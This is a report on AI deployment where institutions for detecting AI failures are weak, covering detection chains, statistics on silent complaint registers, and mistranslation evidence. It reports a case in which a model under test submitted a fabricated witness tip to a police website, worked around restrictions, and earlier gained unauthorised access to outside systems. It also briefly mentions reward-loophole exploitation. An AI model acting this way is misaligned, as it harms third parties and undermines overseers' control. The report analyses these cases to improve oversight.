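# Deploying capable AI where institutions for detecting its failures are weak

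## What it takes to detect an AI failure

Generative AI is software that writes, translates and answers questions. About 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Clinics, lenders and ministries also build AI into their own services. It sometimes fails. In some places a failure soon reaches someone who can correct it, such as an auditor, a consumer-protection agency, a court or a newspaper. These bodies and channels are *detection institutions*. In many countries and sectors they are scarce or cannot examine software built by a company on another continent. This report covers what happens when capable AI spreads under those conditions, and what companies and governments should do about it. Most of the evidence comes from low- and middle-income countries, but the problem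 occurs in rich ones too.

Two kinds of organisation recur throughout. The *developer* builds the AI model. The *deployer* puts a system built on that model to use.

### From a wrong dose to a correction

In an invented example, a health charity runs a chatbot in a *low-resource language*, one with little text or speech available for training and testing AI. A mother asks how much paracetamol syrup to give a feverish two-year-old. The right answer is a teaspoon, but the language has one everyday word for all spoons, so the mother uses a tablespoon, which holds three times as much, and repeats the dose four times a day. Real translation errors can be cruder. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) relays a United Nations scientific panel's finding that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

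The *detection chain* is the series of steps between the child's poisoning and the correction of the chatbot. First, someone has to notice that something is wrong. This is hard because paracetamol poisoning often begins with vomiting or no symptoms at all, and the liver damage shows a day or more later, so the family may see only the original illness getting worse. Recognizing the poisoning requires a clinic within reach and a health worker who thinks of an overdose. If the child recovers at home, the chain stops at this first step.

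A nurse who does suspect an overdose will probably blame the mother or the pharmacist. To attribute the harm to the chatbot, the nurse has to ask where the instruction came from and look at the message on the phone. That requires staff who know that patients consult chatbots, as well as a record of the conversation, which the charity and the developer may have but the clinic does not.

Then the nurse needs somewhere to report it. A medicines regulator collects reports of bad reactions to drugs, but nothing was wrong with this drug. The developer may have a complaints form, perhaps only in English. A usable channel accepts this kind of complaint in a language the reporter can write, takes little time, and gives some reason to expect a reply. Regulators, consumer-protection agencies and incident registers can supply one. Local associations can too, and Orembo observes that civil society groups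 often see such harms long before formal reporting systems record them.

A single report looks like one mother's mistake, so somebody has to collect the reports in one place and notice when, for example, five from three districts concern the same system and suggest a fault in the software. An investigator then has to ask the chatbot the question again, in the same language and with several wordings, using the model version that was running that week. This requires the charity's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. An *audit*, a structured assessment of a specific system with documented findings, can uncover the same fault before anyone complains.

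Last, someone has to act. The charity could switch off dosing answers in an afternoon, and the developer could correct the model for every deployer that uses it. If neither is willing, action has to come from a regulator that can issue orders, a court that can award damages, or a press that can make inaction embarrassing. The family also needs *redress*, a way to have its loss made good, which repairing the chatbot does not provide.

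A harm leads to a correction only if five steps succeed in sequence: noticing the harm, attributing it to the AI system, reporting it, combining and investigating the reports, and acting on the findings. The success rates of these steps multiply. If each step succeeded half the time once the one before it had succeeded, one harm in 32 would lead to a correction. Perfecting a single step would raise that to one in 16. If any step never succeeded, spending on the other four would not produce any corrections.

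Investigating one case can be enough to fix the fault for everyone. If the chatbot poisons 100 children and each case independently has a 1-in-32 chance of reaching an investigation, the chance that at least one does is about 96 percent. But the cases are not independent where no register exists or the only form is in English. The same step then fails for all 100 children, so more cases do not make detection more likely.

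### Weak detection

*Weak detection* means that one or more steps of the detection chain usually fail. Occasional misses don't count, because every country has them. The term applies to a particular kind of failure in a particular place, not to a whole country. For example, a health ministry may be quick to catch a contaminated syrup but have no way to catch bad advice about a safe one.

Poverty makes weak detection more likely, since laboratories, inspectors and courts cost money, but the two don't always occur together. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, stresses that Africa's 54 countries differ enormously in institutional capacity. Kenya's communications regulator has set up a sandbox to supervise new AI applications, although Orembo adds that the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. Some steps in detection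 are also cheap to repair. For example, a telephone line that takes complaints in the local language costs very little compared with a hospital.

Lacking an AI law is also different from lacking the means to detect failures. A poison centre, a negligence suit or an ordinary consumer agency might still catch an AI's dosing error in a country with no such law. Even a country with a detailed AI act may catch nothing, because AI rules are often poorly enforced.

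Orembo's main argument is that AI safety proposals assume working courts, empowered data protection authorities, reliable electricity and connectivity, formal labour markets that generate records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Under these conditions, a transparency report or a voluntary commitment can be a reasonable tool, because the surrounding institutions "convert disclosure into consequences". Without these conditions, Orembo argues, the same tool stops working or causes new harms.

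Each item on that list supports some step of the chain. Records of income, for instance, let a street trader show that a credit score was wrong. If the charity publishes a notice that nobody has tested its chatbot in the local language, a journalist or judge could make good use of it, but if none takes an interest, the chatbot's dosing answers stay as they are. Orembo's essay makes this mechanism plausible but does not measure it, because it does not compare the results of the same instrument in two countries.

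Weak detection is most easily confused with a bad model. A model's quality determines how often it causes harm, but how long the harm continues depends on detection. Suppose two chatbots each answer 10,000 dosing questions a week. One gets the dose wrong once in 1,000 answers, and a clinic has the fault corrected after two weeks, when it has given 20 wrong doses. The other is the better model, with one error in 10,000 answers, but it does more harm because nobody catches the fault for two years, and by then it has given about 100 wrong doses.

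Orembo makes a related distinction between *model risks* and *deployment risks*. Model risks come from a system's capabilities, such as deceiving people, acting autonomously, mounting cyberattacks, or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise after a system leaves the laboratory and include discrimination, exclusion, surveillance, language failures, and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. Orembo's examples are a credit score that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language no one tested. On this view, a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm in a new setting because the people and institutions around it have changed.

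Orembo accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns but criticizes where governments and companies focus their attention. The AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models, concentrate on model risks, and few Global South countries belong to their network. Countries that cannot evaluate imported systems themselves depend on evidence that others produced under different conditions.

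The two categories overlap more than the essay suggests. A chatbot that handles a language badly has a defect in the model, and a developer who tested that language before release might find it, yet Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks. The distinction works better as a description of which failures pre-release tests are usually designed to find, and the detection chain has to catch whatever those tests miss.

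### A false tip in Philadelphia

If weak detection is distinct from poverty, it should also occur in rich countries. A 2026 case from Philadelphia is hard to classify. The city has a large police department and an active press, and the developer itself found and published the failure.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, submitted a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. It wrote as a witness, who did not exist, recalling someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes the test, in which the model generated and performed example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything "destructive",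 but not from submitting a form.

Nobody at the department read the tip. Its name and contact fields were blank and the notification email went to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, while reviewing old test transcripts. The company had started that review in July with its cybersecurity tests and left the tests it thought less risky until last. Officers found the submission in their records only after Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups this case with several others and calls their real-world impact "minimal". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the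 tip "unacceptable".

The police failed at the first step of the chain for 81 days, and they would probably have failed at the second as well. A detective who read the tip would have had good reason to attribute it to a crank or a mistaken witness, because the evidence that software wrote it was in Anthropic's transcripts. Reporting then depended on Anthropic, which took nine days to tell the police. The company says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. Novaknown objects that, by the police's account, Anthropic had shut down the test the same day it found the tip.

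The police then quickly issued a public rebuke, which national outlets carried. Anthropic soon cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It also began changing its training to curb what it calls "persistence", the model's tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

One could reasonably argue that this was not weak detection, since the chain did reach its end. The event was also closer to a *near miss*, in which an AI system almost causes harm, than to an *AI incident*, in which it causes or contributes to actual harm. A near miss leaves no injured person to complain, so slow discovery is unsurprising.

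But one company carried out almost every step before the last. ABC News mentions three earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and Anthropic found those too by reviewing its own transcripts. When a model under test acts on an outsider's website, the outsider's part of the chain may well fail more often than not. That would be weak detection under the definition above, in one of the richest countries in the world. The evidence that it usually fails is thin, though, because a list of what Anthropic's review found leaves out anything a website's owner noticed first.

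Anthropic saved the chain in Philadelphia by reading its own logs, which it could do easily because it was running the test itself. But the charity's chatbot has a separate developer and deployer, and few of the developer's staff are likely to read the language. A transcript that recommends "one spoon" also looks normal, whereas an invented murder witness stands out to anyone who opens the file.

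### What "adoption outpaces oversight" means

Microsoft's figures suggest that AI is spreading faster in rich countries than in poor ones. People often say that adoption outpaces oversight, which is easy to mistake for a claim that the opposite is true.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
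| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |

In the latest interval, the North gained 2.8 points and the South gained 1.3. The difference is smaller relative to where each started, but the North still grew faster, at about 11 percent compared with about 9 percent in the South.

The claim makes sense as a comparison within one country or sector, where it means that the number of people AI affects is growing faster than the local capacity to detect and correct its failures. In Laos, for example, the share of AI users rose by 31 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. For oversight to keep pace, Laos would have had to increase its capacity to take complaints, examine systems and order corrections by roughly a third in less than a year. Norway's adoption rate has no bearing on whether Laos managed that.

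The level of use matters as well as its growth. Microsoft's regional and world averages imply that what it classes as the Global South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people and more than two-thirds of its generative AI users. Even if adoption stopped growing, those users would still depend on whatever institutions they have now for detecting AI failures.

Microsoft acknowledges that these numbers are an imperfect measure. It derives them from aggregated, anonymised data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of operating systems and devices, internet access and population. The adjustments probably affect the estimates most where people reach AI mainly by phone and seldom through Microsoft's software. Anyone who used AI at least once in the period is counted, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts the same as one who consults it daily about a sick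 child. Microsoft's map also marks some economies as having insufficient data.

Microsoft's measure also leaves out people who are affected by AI but don't use it, such as a farmer whose lender scores loan applications with AI or a patient whose nurse consults a chatbot. These people can be harmed by an AI failure, and they have less reason than a user to suspect that AI was involved. The number of people exposed to AI failures is therefore larger than the number Microsoft counts, by an unknown amount.

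No quarterly series exists for the oversight half of the comparison. Building one would mean counting, for each country, the complaints agencies resolved, the systems auditors examined and the faults corrected as a result. The nearest substitute is the number of recorded AI incidents, only a small share of which come from Africa. That number depends on the same institutions whose strength is in question.

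## Why an absence of reports says little

The more complaints a harmful system would have produced, the more strongly an absence of complaints suggests that a deployer's system is safe. The calculations below use invented figures to estimate how many a harmful system would have produced.

### From harms to reports

Suppose a million people use the charity's chatbot, and it harms one user in 10,000 each year, or 100 people. A harm appears in a register only if it gets through the first three steps of the detection chain. The third step, reporting, has three parts: the person must know of a channel that takes this kind of complaint, the person must use it, and its staff must log the report under the chatbot rather than, for instance, the pharmacy that sold the syrup. Each probability below assumes that everything before it succeeded.

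| | Weak detection | Strong detection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| That person attributes it to the chatbot | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The person knows of a suitable channel | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The person sends a report | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Staff log the report correctly | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of harms that reach the register | 0.45% | 9.45% |
| Expected reports a year | 0.45 | about 9.5 |

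Even the strong system misses nine harms in ten. Each probability in its column is at most three times the corresponding one for the weak system, yet it produces 21 times as many reports. If an investigator needs five reports before suspecting the software, the wait averages about six months under strong detection and about 11 years under weak detection. By then the chatbot has harmed about 50 people under strong detection and about 1,100 under weak detection.

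Raising the lowest probability can shorten the wait the most. If the charity publicised a complaints line well enough to raise the third figure in the weak column from 0.2 to 0.6, the wait would fall from 11 years to under four. Raising the first figure from 0.5 to 0.7, perhaps by training health workers to recognise overdoses, would cut it only to about eight years.

### What a silent year proves

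Suppose nobody knows the chatbot's harm rate, and a year passes without a report. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses about that rate by multiplying them by the probability of a year without reports under the first hypothesis, divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the harm rate is either one in 10,000 users a year or one-tenth of that, and the two rates are equally likely at first. If reports arrive independently at an average of *m* a year, the probability of a year with none is e^(−m). Under weak detection, *m* is 0.45 for the higher rate and 0.045 for the lower, so the probability of a year without reports is 64 percent at the higher rate and 96 percent at the lower. Such a year therefore lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

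Under strong detection, the higher rate would produce about 9.5 reports a year, and the probability of getting none is less than one in 10,000. The lower rate would produce no reports in 39 percent of years. After one year without reports, the probability that the higher rate is the true one is about 0.02 percent. That probability falls to 5 percent after about four months without reports under strong detection, but takes more than seven years to do so under weak detection.

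The starting odds matter much more when detection is weak. Someone who began 90 percent sure of the higher rate would still be 86 percent sure after a year without reports under weak detection, but only 0.2 percent sure under strong detection. Because the register provides so little information when detection is weak, most of the effort has to go into choosing the starting odds well. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using all the available information to do this. For a chatbot, that could include its error rate in tests in the same language, or the record of the same model in a country with better reporting.

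In practice, people are also unsure how good detection is. Suppose weak and strong detection are also equally likely. After a year without reports, the probability that detection is weak rises from 50 percent to 80 percent, while the probability of the higher harm rate falls from 50 percent to 32 percent. A regulator would then have learned more about its complaints system than about the chatbot, and might sensibly start by sending in a few test complaints to see whether anyone logs them.

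### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for bounding a risk that has not yet materialised. If an event has not occurred in *n* observed uses, its rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

If the true failure rate is *p* and uses are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 uses without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent.

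During the boom in endoscopic surgery, some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) stressed that a complication absent from a series can still happen. For any series of more than 30 patients, they recommended dividing 3 by the number of patients to estimate the highest rate consistent with seeing no complications, at 95 percent confidence. A surgeon with 50 complication-free operations can therefore rule out only complication rates above about 6 percent.

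By the rule of three, if no failures are seen in *n* uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*. The rule assumes that every failure would have been seen. A surgeon usually finds out if a patient dies on the table, but a chatbot's deployer sees only a share, *s*, of failures. The rate of detected failures is then *p* × *s*. A clean record bounds that product at about 3/*n*, so the bound on the true rate is about 3/(*n* × *s*).

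For a chatbot with a million users and no reports in a year, the correction makes a large difference:

| Share of harms detected (*s*) | Most harms a year consistent with silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 9.45% (strong detection) | about 32 |
| 0.45% (weak detection) | about 670 |
| 0% | no limit |

In this example, the chatbot harms 100 people a year. A charity that applied the uncorrected rule under weak detection would conclude that it harms at most three, although the record is consistent with more than 600.

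The corrected formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of *s*, which can't be calculated from a register alone because a register contains only the cases that reached it. Someone has to find harms another way, such as through a household survey or a review of hospital admissions, and then check what share of them the register holds. It would be unwise to assume that *s* is high, since hospitals under-report even failures of medical devices, which regulators have monitored for decades.

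The rule of three can also mislead people comparing products. Suppose one chatbot has no failures in 10,000 monitored conversations and another has one. The rule gives the first an upper bound of three failures per 10,000, while the ordinary estimate for the second is one per 10,000, so the chatbot with the better record looks three times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods this way and adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Winkler, Smith and Fryback likewise object to treating a cautious bound as a best guess. The bound helps in judging how much a clean record can rule out, but a buyer choosing between chatbots needs an estimate of each one's likely harm rate.

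### More cases for each investigator

The probability of detecting a failure may fall as a system spreads, because investigators have limited time. If the number of users doubles every year and the number of investigators grows by 10 percent a year, after five years there are 32 times as many users but about 1.6 times as many investigators. If cases rise in line with users, each investigator then has about 20 times as many. An investigator who could just keep up with 50 cases in the first year would receive about 1,000 in the sixth and leave 95 percent of them uninvestigated.

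Annual doubling is plausible for a popular new service but too fast for AI use as a whole. Worldwide, the share of working-age people using generative AI rose by only 1.5 percentage points between the second half of 2025 and early 2026, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *Seeing Around the Bend*. Microsoft's figures for the Global South imply growth of roughly 20 percent a year. At that pace, the load per investigator would rise by about 55 percent in five years. In a country where AI use is growing as fast as in Laos, it would double or triple. These increases are far smaller than a twentyfold rise, but they would still strain an agency that already has a backlog. The estimates may be too low if each person uses AI more often over time.

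Investigators can save a lot of work by grouping cases. If 1,000 complaints describe the same fault in the same chatbot, one investigation may settle them all. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, have proposed recording such cases as "variants", which share a cause, a type of harm and a system with an incident already on file. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) explains that variants are needed because even a small probability of error can affect thousands of people when a language model has millions of users. But grouping depends on details that reports often lack. The editors found that accounts of crashes involving automated cars frequently gave no technical information that would distinguish one kind of failure from another.

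### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Multiplying averages underestimates the number of reports when the same people tend to succeed or fail at every step. Suppose half of the chatbot's users live in towns with strong detection and half in villages with weak detection. Averaging each row of the first table and multiplying the results predicts 2.7 reports a year. The expected number is actually about five, because a townsperson who notices a harm is also more likely to know where to report it. About 95 percent of those reports come from the towns. The register would seem to the charity to work better than predicted, but it would contain almost no reports of a fault that affects only the villages' dialect.

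Some harms never enter the chain because no individual can notice them. Suppose a lender's model should reject 10 percent of informal traders but rejects 12 percent. One in six of the rejected traders is a victim of the fault, but none of them can tell whether they are among the victims. Paeth and colleagues describe such harms as "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Their example is YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, even if the effect on the public was serious. For harms of this kind *s* is zero, so an absence of complaints would not bound the rate, however long it lasted. Finding these harms requires comparing outcomes across groups, using data that the lender or platform usually holds.

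Leaving out the press has the opposite effect on the model, making detection look slower than it is. A reporter who obtains the charity's chat logs can expose the dosing fault even if no family has complained. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a reporter does this, the average wait is ten years, slightly shorter than the 11 years that five reports take under weak detection. The press and the complaints system also fail for different reasons, so having both is better than either average wait suggests.

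The global record also depends on the press. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AI Incident Database, it held more than 750 incidents, which its editors had drawn mainly from media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the database's yearly totals, cautions that they are probably too low because of this reliance on the media. A country with few technology reporters can therefore have few recorded incidents even if many harms occur there.

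The number of entries in a register is also a poor guide to the number of victims. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues ask whether a register should record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family, and either answer is defensible. If it is recorded as one, it adds no more to a country's total than a single faulty chatbot does, so a ministry that compares its country's total with another's could misjudge which country had more victims.

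### Does automation remove the people who notice?

AI may also weaken detection directly, by replacing people who would have caught its mistakes. A benefits clerk who has handled files from the same district for ten years may see at once that a widow's payment is wrong. If software decides the claim and the clerk is gone, the widow has to notice the error herself. Michelle Malonza stated a broader form of this worry in the title of a March 2026 piece for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group: *How Automation-First AI Adoption in the Global South Could Amplify AI Risk*.

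In the weak column of the chain, someone notices a harm half the time. That would be the case if victims noticed 20 percent of harms by themselves and staff independently noticed 37.5 percent. If the office then dismissed the staff and nothing else changed, the expected number of reports would fall from 0.45 a year to 0.18, and the wait for five reports would grow from 11 years to 28. A minister could easily present this 60 percent drop in complaints as proof that automation worked.

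An opinion article in The Asset predicts that embedding AI in fragmented and outdated administrative systems in Latin America and parts of Europe will most likely eliminate middle-skill jobs. The article is about employment, but many people in those jobs handle the files in which errors show up, so losing them could also mean that fewer errors are noticed. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence not rush into AI* warns of "premature automation", meaning the adoption of AI before a country has the digital foundations to use it productively. It draws a comparison with Ghana's state-led factories of the 1950s and 1960s, which faltered partly because they depended on imported inputs. An office that buys an AI system without training anyone to check it could similarly come to depend on the foreign vendor to tell it about its own mistakes.

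Moving decisions from clerks to AI would weaken the ordinary means of holding officials to account. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Good Governance* (2026), published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes accountability as requiring independent oversight that keeps civil servants' actions open to scrutiny. An ombudsman can summon a clerk and ask why a widow's payment stopped. If the payment stopped because of a foreign vendor's software, whoever takes over from the clerk may be unable to explain why.

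The effect is probably not always so large. Clerks overlook errors, and some cause them or take bribes to ignore them. A clerk's hurried decision may leave no record, while software can log every case, as Anthropic's transcripts did in Philadelphia. Many AI services also replace nobody. If the nearest nurse is a day's walk away, a dosing chatbot does not replace someone who would have spotted the overdose. AI may even help people complain. *Africa in The Age of Agentic Shift*, from the newsletter afruturist, suggests that AI agents could act as clerks for small African firms that lack legal and administrative support, but warns that agents can spread a mistake quickly where oversight is weak.

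The argument is therefore most convincing for offices where staff used to see each case and could object, such as benefits agencies and bank branches. Even there, offices lose this check by dismissing everyone who can recognise an error, which automation does not require. An office could keep a few experienced clerks to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's answer. If they rechecked 300 decisions a month and reliably recognised mistakes, a month with no mistakes would indicate an error rate of at most about 1 percent, even if no claimant knew how to complain.

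## How systems tested elsewhere fail in new conditions

The detection chain is needed because developers can miss faults like the dosing one when they test a model before release. A good test score is evidence only about conditions like those of the test. A model that answers 99 percent of English dosing questions correctly may still get doses wrong in a language that uses one word for spoons of every size.

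*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, ILINA Program, 2026) describes two mistakes that evaluators make. The *framing trap* is testing a model's answers without the people, infrastructure and customs around it. The *portability trap* is assuming that what worked in one society will work in another. Evaluators can avoid one trap and still fall into the other. A trial with nurses in a Boston hospital avoids the framing trap, but its result may not hold in rural Ethiopia.

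A system can pass its tests and still fail in use because the language, infrastructure or working routines are different, because its training data left out the people it now serves, or because its users cannot check its answers.

### From antibiotics to insecticides

The mistranslation that Orembo relays appears in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 experts published in July. It involves Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes settings unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the local language and culture. The report does not name the software or describe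 how researchers found the errors.

The examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google Translate on English sentences, 500 translated into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization web pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes. Native speakers rated whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

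The software translated 46.6 percent of the discharge sentences inadequately, compared with 38.5 percent of the general health sentences. It consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, regardless of the sentence's source. In other sentences, it dropped the "non" from an instruction to put no weight on a limb, changed a limit of 5 pounds to 5 kilograms, and omitted a drug's name from its dosing instructions.

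A patient using Google Translate would probably encounter errors less often than this. To get a wide range of errors, the researchers translated sentences into the target language and back, then deliberately included many that came back badly changed. The sentences were also test items, not messages to real patients. But mistranslating a word every time is a serious fault, whatever the average error rate.

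An ordinary quality test could easily miss these mistranslations. When Nigatu and colleagues scored the Amharic health sentences with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, the result was about 48 out of 100, which developers usually consider good. BLEU gives no extra weight to words whose mistranslation could kill someone. Nigatu and colleagues suspect that these words go wrong because the training text rarely uses them in their medical sense. For instance, it may have many examples of "mass" meaning a collection and hardly any of it meaning a lump.

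### Patients missing from the data

A model can understand patients' language well and still misjudge their illnesses if diseases are more or less common where they live than in its training data. Suppose a triage tool is trained on data from hospitals where one feverish patient in 1,000 has malaria, and a certain set of symptoms is ten times as common in malaria as in other fevers. In those hospitals, a patient with these symptoms has about a 1 percent chance of having malaria, so the tool is right to suggest something else. In a district where one feverish patient in five has malaria, the chance is about 71 percent, and the same suggestion would usually be wrong. Testing the tool on more patients from the original hospitals would not reveal the problem.

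Only about 1 percent of the world's health data comes from African countries, according to Ireri and colleagues. They argue that African doctors also learn from research done elsewhere but adjust as they treat local patients, whereas an AI system may not adjust unless someone retrains and tests it.

The UN panel reports that an AI assistant in an unnamed country's national health app was 93 percent accurate at first-line triage, while a comparable foreign product was 85 percent accurate. The foreign product was therefore wrong about twice as often. A lack of local patients in its training data could explain the difference, but the panel does not give a cause. The local tool may instead have handled the language better or followed the national guidelines more closely.

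### Clinics without power or specialists

Some advice is correct only if the services it depends on exist. A chatbot that tells a worried parent to see a doctor today would pass most safety tests, but that advice is useless if the nearest doctor is two days away. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 physicians, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

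According to the UN panel, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from preventable blindness. It worked alongside an existing care network that treated the people it identified. Without that network, the same software would have identified people with the disease but not prevented their blindness.

Poor infrastructure can also change which model people use. The most capable models run in distant data centres, so a clinic with intermittent internet may run a small model on its own computer instead. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested how such models handle health questions in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and asked five small models and one frontier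 model each question in English and Hausa. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partially correct one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one.

The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Harmful answers rose from 5 percent in English to 38 percent in Hausa, or to 25 percent if unintelligible text counts as harmful only in an emergency. One model answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. Two of the five had extra medical training, which gave them no advantage in Hausa. Most of these small models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a developer that tested only in English, or only its largest model, would have missed the failure.

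### Users who cannot check the answer

Developers often rely on a person to catch the errors that remain. When AI translates a patient's discharge instructions from English into Tigrinya, there may be nobody who can do this, because neither the doctor nor the patient reads both languages.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, ran a randomized experiment on two aids for physicians judging whether to rely on English-to-Chinese machine translations of discharge instructions. One was an automatic estimate of the translation's quality. The other was a *back-translation*, which turns the Chinese back into English so that the physician can compare it with the original. The quality estimates improved physicians' decisions about when to rely on a translation, but they missed the most clinically severe errors, as *An Interdisciplinary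 Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) notes in reviewing the experiment. Back-translation was better at exposing critical errors. But if software turns "antibiotics" into the Tigrinya for "insecticide" and then turns that word back into "antibiotics", the physician will see nothing wrong.

Pupils using an AI tutor can have a similar problem, because they cannot easily judge how much they are learning. The UN panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice mathematics problems than those without AI, but they underperformed when researchers later tested them. Another group, whose tutor gave hints and led them through the steps, did 127 percent better in practice, and this design reduced the later harm. A developer would probably advertise the practice scores, but no one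 could have predicted the test results from them.

Gabriel and colleagues point out that the people most likely to ask a health chatbot for help are also the least able to spot a bad answer. A wrong answer that is fluent and confident doesn't make the user suspicious the way a garbled one does, so the detection chain fails at its first step.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Ireri and colleagues place these local conditions within a general account of risk. A *hazard* is a source of danger, a *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets the danger do harm, and *exposure* is the contact between the two. For the dosing chatbot, the hazard is a wrong answer, the vulnerability includes the lack of a nearby clinic, and the exposure grows with the number of parents who ask. A developer's test usually measures only the hazard.

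One example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. It used much the same strategy everywhere, centered on sustained spraying, and succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The disease was the same, but many African health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while money went to eradication, and large areas with malaria had little public health infrastructure.

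The paper uses this account as a basis for finding *severe* risks, which it defines as risks of sudden harm that would not have happened without the AI. The harm must also meet one of three thresholds: death or grave injury to thousands of people, hundreds of casualties within weeks, or economic damage equal to 5 percent of a country's GDP.

The economic figure deliberately departs from the frontier companies' thresholds, which are in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues calculate that a loss of $200 billion would be about 150 percent of Kenya's annual output but only 6 percent of Britain's. For São Tomé and Príncipe, the African country with the smallest economy, 5 percent of GDP is about $41 million. A company using its own threshold could therefore classify a loss that ruined a small country as less than severe.

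Requiring a severe risk to be sudden is harder to defend where detection is weak. The paper says that 1,000 deaths over a decade would be better understood as a societal impact than as a severe risk, partly because slow harms are easier to manage. But they are easier to manage only if somebody notices them. A chatbot that poisoned 100 children a year for ten years would fall outside the definition, although its harm could last that long because nobody detected it. The paper says such harms need other methods, not that they are unimportant. Its threshold is a reasonable way to choose which emergencies to test for first, but it would be a poor way to decide which failures a country should be able to detect.

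The paper also asks whether Africa could produce its own kinds of *misalignment*, in which a model fails to follow its developers' intentions. It considers three possible origins:

- **The training method.** The mathematics of optimisation is the same everywhere. A model that has learned to exploit a loophole in its reward will do so in Lagos or London.
- **The model's architecture.** African developers use the same basic designs as everyone else, with the same built-in tendencies.
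- **The data.** African languages, values and circumstances do differ from those in most training data. But the authors regard all human data as samples from one broad distribution, so a mismatch between training and use is a universal problem.

They conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose universal failures than to create distinct kinds of misalignment. The argument is theoretical, with no tests of any model, and its third part is the least secure. Even if the kinds of failure are the same everywhere, they could be much more common in some places. Still, if the conclusion is right, a developer that tests its model in Lagos may discover faults that also affect users in London.

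### How far the gap with English has closed

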